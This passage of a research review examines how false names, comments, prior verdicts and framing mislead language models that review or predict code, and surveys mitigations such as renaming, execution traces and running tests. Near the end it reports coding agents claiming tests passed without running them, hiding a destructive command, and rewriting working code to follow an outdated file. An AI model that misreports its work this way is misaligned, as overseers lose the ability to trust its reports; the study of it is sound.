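| Mistral Small 3.1 | 6.7 | 35.9 | 5.3 | 60.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.1 | 57.3 | 3.6 | 74.7 |

When asked for an explanation and a corrected program, GPT-4o became even stricter and rejected 73% of the correct HumanEval programs. The most common reason models gave for rejecting correct code was faulty logic (48% of cases). In another 14%, they cited a requirement that wasn't in the task. Some rejections may be fair, because MBPP's task descriptions are often a single sentence and leave details open.

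This is evidence against a general habit of trusting the description. It is weaker evidence about false comments, because the code had no comments that called it correct or described it wrongly, and the prompt asked directly whether the code met the requirement.

The kind of bug also matters a lot. GPT-4o accepted only 2% to 4% of the buggy programs here, but 37% of the incorrect Python contest solutions in Moon and colleagues' test, even without added comments. On QuixBugs, Jin and Chen's third benchmark, which contains small versions of classic algorithms, Mistral Small 3.1 accepted 40% of the buggy programs. The people who wrote the contest solutions presumably thought their code was correct, as most programmers do when they send code for review. Bugs in real projects may therefore be more like the ones in those solutions than like faults that researchers inserted.

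### Telling the reviewer what to expect

Reviewers often learn something about a change before they read it, such as who wrote it or whether it passed an automatic check. People's judgements tend to stay close to the first information they receive (anchoring) and to shift when the same facts are worded differently (framing). *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) reviews evidence that language models show both effects.

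*Words Speak Louder Than Code* (Shahriar, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested this on security review. Eight models judged 435 C and C++ functions with a security flaw and 435 harmless counterparts. In one test, the prompt included a claim that an automated analysis had marked the code either safe or vulnerable. The next table shows the difference, in percentage points, between the share of functions each model flagged after reading "vulnerable" and the share it flagged after reading "safe". A negative number means the model flagged fewer functions after reading "vulnerable".

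| Model | Flawed functions | Harmless functions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | +40.9 | +44.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +28.1 | +32.4 |
| Qwen3 Coder | +27.7 | +24.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | +25.4 | +20.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +9.2 | +9.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +4.3 | +5.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | −9.3 | −10.9 |
| Mistral Small 3 | −9.4 | −13.5 |

Six models followed the earlier verdict to some extent, and two moved against it. A milder statement, that the code had passed or failed the checks before merging, made no significant difference to GPT-5.2 on the C and C++ functions and had a smaller effect on Claude (10 points on flawed functions). It reversed the direction of Mistral's response, to +21.6.

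In every row, the two numbers are similar. The earlier verdict changed how readily a model flagged code, but not how well it told flawed code from harmless code. Shahriar and colleagues conclude that the models used the verdict as a shortcut instead of analysing the code.

The models were poor at this task to begin with, though. Half of the functions were flawed, so random flagging would be right 50% of the time, and these models were right 49% to 55% of the time when they flagged a function. A reviewer who can hardly tell flawed functions from sound ones has good reason to follow an earlier analysis, and doing so would raise both numbers. Because the models were close to guessing, the results may exaggerate the effect on code that models can follow. Consistent with this, the average effect was larger for flaws that require tracking a program's state (16.8 points) than for those with a recognisable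 pattern (10.5).

Framing had the most consistent effect. All eight models flagged more code when the prompt mentioned the damage from a missed flaw than when it mentioned the delays that false alarms cause. GPT-5.2 flagged 21 percentage points more of the flawed functions, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 14 points more. This isn't clearly a mistake either, because a reviewer who is told that false alarms cause delays should need more evidence before flagging code.

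The code author's background mattered less for the three commercial models. Claude's verdicts did not differ significantly depending on whether the author was a senior security engineer or a new junior developer. It flagged 12 flawed functions only when the author was the junior developer, and 15 only when the author was the senior engineer. Shahriar and colleagues read this as two opposite biases that cancel out, but ordinary variation between runs could produce the same pattern.

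A model can also be right that code is flawed but wrong about why. GPT-5.2 flagged nine flawed functions when told that the senior engineer had written them, but missed the flaws when told that a junior had written them or when given no information about the author. When it did flag the functions, it named the real flaw in only two of the nine and a clearly wrong one in five. The prompt's ten-word limit may have made the explanations worse, but a developer who received those reports would often have tried to fix the wrong thing.

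### From short functions to real projects

*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) analysed 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects between 2022 and November 2025. AI reviewers started more than half of them, and over 95% of their opening comments pointed out defects or suggested improvements. Human reviewers did this too, but they also asked what the code was for, discussed tests and explained how the project worked. When documentation and code disagree, as in Hoppscotch, asking the author may be the quickest way to find out which is wrong, but AI reviewers rarely asked questions.

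Developers adopted 16.6% of the code changes suggested by AI reviewers, compared with 56.5% of those suggested by people. They may have passed over some correct AI suggestions, since a program is easier to ignore than a colleague and the AI reviewers made more suggestions.

AI reviewers now also check code that AI wrote. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, identified 2.8 million pull requests (proposed changes to a project) from coding agents up to April 2026. An AI tool had reviewed at least 248,641 of them, and in 208,145 of those cases the same product had written and reviewed the code. People may also have reviewed these changes, and the product may have used different models to write and review the code.

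Neither study counts the bugs that AI reviewers missed, let alone those they missed because of a false name or comment. The experiments that do vary the text around the code use short programs or single functions. The newest models they test are GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which are no longer the leading models.

False text could matter less in a real project, where the reviewer can read the tests and the code that calls a function, and an agent can often run the program. It could also matter more, because long programs are harder to trace and a change often calls functions whose definitions the reviewer doesn't see, so the reviewer has to rely mainly on the functions' names. C4RLLaMA's fall from 83% to 8% shows that benchmark results may not carry over. A direct test would give the same reviewer real changes with known bugs, showing each change with accurate comments, with no comments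 and with false comments.

### When AI writes the code, the comments and the summary

Suppose a coding agent writes the function `drop_expired`, its docstring and the pull request description. The description will probably say that the change removes all expired times, because that was the request. It matches the docstring and the function's name, so a person who compares only these texts will find no conflict, even though all three are wrong about what the code does.

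Agreement between a docstring and a summary would be better evidence that both are right if they had separate authors. Suppose each misdescribes the code one time in twenty (an invented figure). If their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong only one time in 400. If both come from the same misunderstanding, both could be wrong as often as one time in twenty, and the second would add no evidence. No study appears to have tested how often a model's code, comments and summary agree with one another but misdescribe the program.

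An AI reviewer could add a fourth text with the same mistake. Shen and colleagues found that model-written summaries sometimes follow misleading names, so a reviewer may repeat the author's claim in its summary without checking it. Using a different model might help, but names and comments have been found to influence models from several companies, so their mistakes are probably not fully independent.

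In *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) examined 23,247 pull requests from five coding agents and classed 1.7% of the descriptions as clearly not matching the code change. Among the partly or wholly mismatched descriptions they read by hand, the most common fault (45%) was claiming changes the agent had not made.

Their automatic measure compares the length of the description with the size of the change, and checks whether the agent edited the kinds of file the description mentions and whether the wording fits the type of task. It would flag a description that mentions new tests when there are none, but it would not detect that `drop_expired` leaves an expired time in the list, because it doesn't check what the code does. In a hand-checked sample, it also missed nearly half of the mismatches it was meant to find,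 so the 1.7% figure is a poor guide to how often summaries misdescribe behaviour.

Developers accepted 28% of the mismatched pull requests and 80% of the others, but GitHub Copilot accounts for much of this difference, so it may not mean that people usually notice mismatches. Copilot produced more than half of the mismatched pull requests, and developers accepted only 3% of those. Some of them may have been unfinished, since Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to look out for empty changes and phrases like "I'm starting to work on it". Based on the published figures, developers accepted about 62% of the mismatched pull requests from the other four agents combined.

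People may also be examining each line less closely. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) tracks human review in open-source projects for AI research and development. By June 2026, human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level for changes with traceable AI use and to 46% for other changes. People still reviewed about 80% of the changes without traceable AI use, the same share as before. Comments may have declined because reviewers pay less attention, or because changes have become longer or need fewer corrections.

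Plain-language descriptions can still make oversight easier. *Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming* (2026) looks at bugs that a person could recognise from a description of what generated code does, such as dropping records that the user wanted to keep. For 86% to 91% of these bugs, the faulty line of the description and a few lines around it were enough to see the problem. This requires the description to match what the code actually does. A description of `drop_expired` would have to mention that the loop skips the item after each one it removes. A model that wrote the description from the request or the docstring would leave this out.

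## What reduces the effect?

Running the program is the best way to answer a question about its behaviour, because Python returns the same result whatever the names suggest. But a run only shows what the program does on the inputs tested. In older models, warnings in the prompt and extra training on renamed code have reduced the harm from false names but not removed it. Training on recorded program runs makes models much better at predicting outputs, but there appears to be no published test of whether it also makes them rely less on false names.

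### Warning the model

Shen and colleagues tried two kinds of prompt on the summarising task from Face/Off. In one, they included examples of renamed programs with correct summaries. In the other, they told the model that someone might have altered the names, and asked it to replace them with placeholders before summarising. They also tried both together.

The warnings made the prompt longer but barely changed scores on programs with their original names. Several scores on programs with borrowed names improved, but a gap always remained. GPT-3.5-turbo's best prompt raised its score from 12.8 to about 14, still below the 15.0 it got when software had put in the placeholders.

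Replacing every name correctly before summarising should have worked about as well as giving the model ready-made placeholders. The model may have made mistakes in the renaming, or the false names may still have influenced it because they were still in the prompt. Software that replaces the names before the model sees the program avoids both problems.

Instructions can help much more when the model already understands the code and only has to decide which source to follow. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, agents built on two 2026 models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, matched the existing code in 4.2% of their choices. Adding one sentence to the user's own settings, saying that existing code takes precedence over documentation, raised this to 91.4%.

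Without the sentence, the Claude agent pointed out the conflict in 79 of its 80 runs but still mostly followed the outdated file. The GPT agent rewrote working code to match the file in 20 of 80 runs, which broke the project's tests in 17 of them. With the sentence, neither agent did this.

That may be why the sentence worked so well, whereas telling models to ignore false comments made almost no difference to direct answers in the experiments by Lam and colleagues. Those models had to work out a result, and a rule about which source to trust doesn't help with that. The sentence also has a drawback, which the experiment that tested it could not measure because the instruction file was always the outdated source. If a team has just adopted a new convention and not yet updated its code, an agent with this rule will keep writing the old way.

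### Fine-tuning on renamed code

Shen and colleagues also trained three small models further on summarising programs. They trained one version of each model on programs with their original names, one on the same programs with placeholder names, and one on an equal mix. The table gives their scores on the same word-overlap scale.

| Model | Trained on | Original names | Placeholders | Borrowed names |
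|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | Original names | 19.5 | 13.8 | 9.8 |
| CodeBERT | Placeholders | 18.5 | 15.8 | 13.8 |
| CodeBERT | Mix | 19.3 | 15.9 | 10.4 |
| CodeT5 | Original names | 22.6 | 16.8 | 11.7 |
| CodeT5 | Placeholders | 20.9 | 19.2 | 15.0 |
| CodeT5 | Mix | 22.7 | 19.3 | 12.3 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | Original names | 22.2 | 13.6 | 12.3 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | Placeholders | 20.7 | 17.9 | 16.0 |
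| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | Mix | 21.3 | 17.8 | 13.2 |

Training on placeholders raised the scores with borrowed names by 3 to 4 points and lowered the scores with original names by 1 to 2, roughly halving the gap between them. Training on the mix kept most of the performance on original names but raised the scores with borrowed names by less than a point.

Much of the improvement seems to come from the models getting better at reading code without useful names, and less from resisting false ones. The difference between the last two columns measures the extra harm from false names. Training on placeholders reduced this difference from 3.9 to 2.0 points for CodeBERT and from 5.1 to 4.3 for CodeT5, but increased it slightly for DeepSeek-Coder. Training on the mix increased it for all three models, perhaps because half of the programs in the mix had accurate names, so a model could still do well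 by trusting descriptive names.

*Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks* (2026) also found a modest benefit from fine-tuning other small models on altered inputs. Small changes to the input lowered the models' scores by an average of 12.8% after ordinary fine-tuning and 8.2% after fine-tuning on altered inputs. Models trained on altered inputs solved 29.9% of unaltered tasks, against 30.9% after ordinary fine-tuning. The clearest gains were against changes to individual characters, which are more like typing errors than false names.

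### Learning from recorded runs

Models normally learn about code by reading it. Another approach is to run programs, record what happens at each step, and train the model to predict the record. For compute_max([3, 9, 4]), a record would look like this, with only the values that have changed since the previous step:

| Values before the line runs | Line that runs next |
|---|---|
| values = [3, 9, 4] | `result = 0` |
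| result = 0 | `for v in values:` |
| v = 3 | `result = result + v` |
| result = 3 | `for v in values:` |
| v = 9 | `result = result + v` |
| result = 12 | `for v in values:` |
| v = 4 | `result = result + v` |
| result = 16 | `for v in values:` |
| no change | `return result`, which returns 16 |

The model receives the function and the input, then predicts the lines and values one after another. Training adjusts it whenever its prediction differs from the record. If it relied on the function's name, it would predict 9 in the sixth row instead of the recorded 12, and training would correct it.

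Meta used this method for its Code World Model, a 32-billion-parameter model released in September 2025. According to *CWM* (2025), the training data included records from more than 120 million Python functions, as well as from contest solutions and the tests of real projects.

The researchers trained smaller, 8-billion-parameter models on different mixtures of data to measure what the records contributed. Adding the records raised accuracy on CRUXEval's output-prediction task from 44.6% to 73.9%, but the score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems for a model to fix, barely changed, going from 18.6% to 18.4%. Adding recordings of agents working on software projects then raised the SWE-bench Verified score to 22.1%, with almost no effect on output prediction. Better output prediction therefore did not by itself make the models better at repairing software.

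The full model was still more accurate when it wrote out its steps. It got 66.6% of the CRUXEval outputs right when it answered directly, 87.7% when it wrote a full record first, and 94.3% with an ordinary chain of thought, which used more than twice as many tokens as the record.

Written records can also be wrong. *Debugging code world models* (Rahmani, 2026) found that text made up 46% of the outputs on CRUXEval but accounted for 73% of the model's wrong answers, probably because of how models split text into tokens. The separator "-." is a single token by itself, but inside "a-.-.b" the same characters belong to different tokens, so the model can fail to find it. In long runs, the model often made up a next line that wasn't in the program, and every later value was then wrong. When Rahmani supplied the correct lines, the model still had the right values 90% of the time after 128 steps.

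Several groups have since developed the method further:

- Maimon, Yoran and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models*, turned the records into explanations in ordinary English. Training on these raised Qwen2.5 7B from 48.5% to 75.5% on CRUXEval's output task. Models trained this way could also predict how their own contest solutions would behave and choose the most promising one, which raised the share of problems solved by up to 5.5 points.
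- *CodeAlchemy* (2026) describes a collection of 1.3 million programs with records, in 14 programming languages.
- *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python* (2026) trains models to predict a program's values after a debugging command, such as one to run on to a chosen line.

Training on such records does not always help. *Can LLMs Compress (and Decompress)?* (2026) reports that it did not overcome QwQ-32B's failures on a test in which models must carry out an algorithm and then reverse it.

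None of these papers appears to test programs with false names. The training may still help somewhat, because a model that traces more accurately has less need to guess from names. But most names in the training programs are accurate, so the records rarely contradict them. A model could therefore learn to trace without learning to distrust names. Explanations in English might even encourage the trained model to rely on names. The model that writes these explanations sees the program's names, and Maimon and colleagues discard an explanation only if it reaches the wrong final output. An explanation that relied on a slightly wrong name to describe a step would pass if its final output was right.

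Meta's 8-billion-parameter models would be well suited to testing whether training on records reduces reliance on names. Researchers could give the versions trained with and without records the same programs, once with placeholder names and once with false names. If the records reduce that reliance, the gap between the two scores should be smaller for the version trained with them. Higher scores on both, with the same gap, would only show that the model had become better at tracing.

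### Removing or correcting the text

Deleting a false comment removes its influence, and having no comment may do little harm. *Reversa* (2026) cites experiments by Macke and Doyle in which incorrect documentation harmed models' understanding of code, but missing or incomplete documentation did not necessarily do the same harm.

The difficulty is knowing which text is false. *The Working Set of a Coding Agent* (Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues, 2026) measured how a file of written standards, such as a rule to store money as whole cents, affects how often coding agents choose the better of two ways to write something. The agents chose the better way 100% of the time with a correct file, 0% with a file that demanded the worse way, and 33% with no file and only existing code to learn from.

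Mohammadi and colleagues conclude that deleting an outdated file is better than keeping it. For a file of unknown quality that is correct with probability q, their figures imply that an agent with the file will choose the better way 100q percent of the time on average, compared with 33% without it. Deleting the file therefore helps only if q is below about one third. Most comments and names in real code are far more reliable than that, so removing all of them to protect against a few false ones would usually do more harm than good. These figures come from agents writing new code, though. Someone who only wants to predict the output of a complete function loses less by removing the comments and names.

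Correcting the documentation keeps the useful information. *Natural Language-Focused Software Engineering via Code-Documentation Equivalence* reports that a model's output predictions were 12.8% to 24.5% more accurate with documentation from Documentary, the tool that rewrites docstrings to match the code, than with documentation written by developers or by a simpler tool. The drawback, as with compute_max, is that the new docstring may describe a bug as intended behavior.

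### Comparing answers with and without names

A reviewer can use both the original program and a copy in which software has replaced the names with placeholders and removed the comments. The model answers the same question about each version in a separate session, so it doesn't see the original names when it reads the renamed copy. If the answers differ, someone runs the code to check.

With compute_max([3, 9, 4]), a model that relies on names would answer 9 for the original and, if it traces the code correctly, 16 for the renamed copy. The Face/Off choice test suggests that comparing the two answers could catch such errors. Three of its four models made almost all their mistakes with borrowed names and hardly any with placeholders, so a renamed copy would have exposed most of those mistakes.

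Le and colleagues describe an older method with a similar aim, Cream, from *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2023), which tries to separate the helpful information in names from the misleading. *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?* (2026) lists Cream among earlier methods that made code models more robust. But no study appears to have tested the comparison of two verdicts in code review, and Shen and colleagues caution that their results do not show that renaming is a generally useful safeguard.

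The method works badly if the question is whether the code is correct. Without its names and docstring, the age check from the code review example becomes:

```python
def func0(var0):
    return var0 > 18
```

If a model reports a bug in the original but not in this copy, it may not have been misled, because only the original states the rule. It would be better to ask a different question about each version. The model would read the copy and describe what the code does, such as "returns True for numbers above 18". It would read the original and say what the author wanted, which is True for anyone aged 18 or over. Comparing the two answers makes the conflict at 18 easy to see.

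Renaming can also change an answer when the original names were accurate. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 20 out of 1,000 functions have false names. If the model changes its answer for half of these and for 5% of the rest, there will be 10 useful warnings and 49 false alarms, so only about one warning in six will be useful. The false alarm rate would depend heavily on the model. GPT-5.2 lost far more accuracy than Gemini 3 Pro when Spiess and colleagues renamed variables, so it would probably produce many more false alarms. Asking about each version several times would help filter out random changes.

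Some names have to stay in the copy because they refer to functions defined elsewhere. If one of those names is false, it will mislead the model in both versions.

### Running the code

Names and comments don't affect the result of running code. For example, running compute_max([3, 9, 4]) gives 16, even though the function's name suggests 9. Running code is also more accurate than asking a model to predict the result, since even the best model Chen and colleagues tested got many of the longer runs wrong.

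Running code on one input doesn't settle how it behaves on others. The function drop_expired, for example, skips the item after each one it removes. Given the list [1, 9, 2] and the time 5, it removes 1, skips 9, then removes 2 and leaves [9], which is correct. It fails on [1, 2, 9] because two expired times are next to each other. A reviewer who tried only the first list would conclude that the docstring was right. Recording every step of the run would help, because the record would show that the loop never checked 9, even though the result was correct.

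Running the code also doesn't show what the result should have been. Checking that takes a test with an expected value, which usually comes from a name, a docstring or a request. *Identifying Inaccurate Descriptions in LLM-generated Code Comments via Test Execution*, a 2024 paper on "document testing", checks comments this way: a model writes tests from a comment, and software then runs them on the code. For compute_max, this would produce the test that expects 9, which fails.

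Huang, Zhang and Harman (2024) studied 11 models in *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation*. On code from real projects, tests the models wrote from incorrect code were 47% worse at detecting bugs than tests they wrote from correct code. Adding an English description of the code improved bug detection by 34%. Such descriptions can mislead a model about what code does, but they also help it write good tests, so removing them from a test writer's prompt would be a mistake.

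### Do coding agents run the right checks?

Coding agents can run programs, but no one appears to have measured how often they do so because a comment conflicts with the code. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) comes closest, with a scenario that checks whether agents find out which is wrong when a test and the code disagree. The paper also compares what agents reported with what they had done. In 5 of 18 runs, Gemini CLI claimed that tests had passed without running any, failed to mention a destructive command, or said almost nothing about its edits. Claude Code did one of these things in 2 of 18 runs, and most of the other agents never did.

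*To Run or Not to Run* (2026) varied how much code three agents could run, from none to an unlimited amount, in 3,000 attempts to fix bugs. Running code used resources even on bugs where it didn't help. This suggests agents should run code selectively, and a conflict between a comment and the code would be a sensible reason to run it.

When agents do run checks, many of the checks don't test whether the problem is fixed. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents*, took the checks that GPT-5.6 Sol had run while fixing 110 bugs and repeated them on the original, faulty code. A check that passes on both versions can't show that the bug is gone. In their example, an agent has to fix how a program formats dates for different countries but tests only that the result is text, a test the faulty version would also have passed.

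Of the 2,548 passing checks that Xu and Wu could compare, 46% also passed on the faulty code or were misleading in some other way. In about 24% of ordinary runs, the agent submitted its fix with no better evidence than such checks. Telling the agent when a check also passed on the faulty code reduced that share by 7.8 percentage points compared with a general reminder to think about its evidence. Repeating the checks on the faulty code took a median of 11 seconds per run. But the feedback did not detectably increase the number of bugs fixed, and with a second model it worked no better than the general reminder.

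Agents also test the wrong part of a program. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) found that in 75.3% of failed runs, the agent either skipped a relevant check of what the user would experience or tested a convenient substitute. For example, an agent's test of an internal routine could pass while the live service still used the old behaviour. Choosing a check requires an idea of what might be wrong, so an agent that believes a false docstring may not try the input that would expose it.

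### What static analysis and proof add

Static analysis tools examine code without running it, so their findings are not limited to particular inputs. Some Python tools warn about any loop that removes items from the list it is going through, which would catch the mistake in drop_expired whatever its docstring says. But these tools look for known kinds of mistake, and adding numbers in a loop is normal, so they are unlikely to flag compute_max. They can also warn about harmless code, and a few, such as DeepBugs, use names as evidence themselves.

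A proof can cover every input. For compute_max, it rests on an *invariant*, a statement that stays true throughout the loop. If the list contains the whole numbers x₁ to xₙ, the invariant after k passes is:

result = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₖ

Before the first pass, k is 0 and result is 0, so the statement holds. If the statement holds after k passes, the next pass adds xₖ₊₁, so it also holds after k + 1. So after the last pass, result is the sum of the whole list. Proof-checking software can confirm each step, and the name compute_max has no effect on the check.

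Someone still has to decide what to prove, and this takes far more effort than running a test. If a model takes the statement from the docstring, it will try to prove that the function always returns the largest number. It will fail, because [3, 9, 4] is a counterexample, and this reveals the bug. If the model takes the statement from the code, it will correctly prove that the function returns the sum, and the bug will remain.
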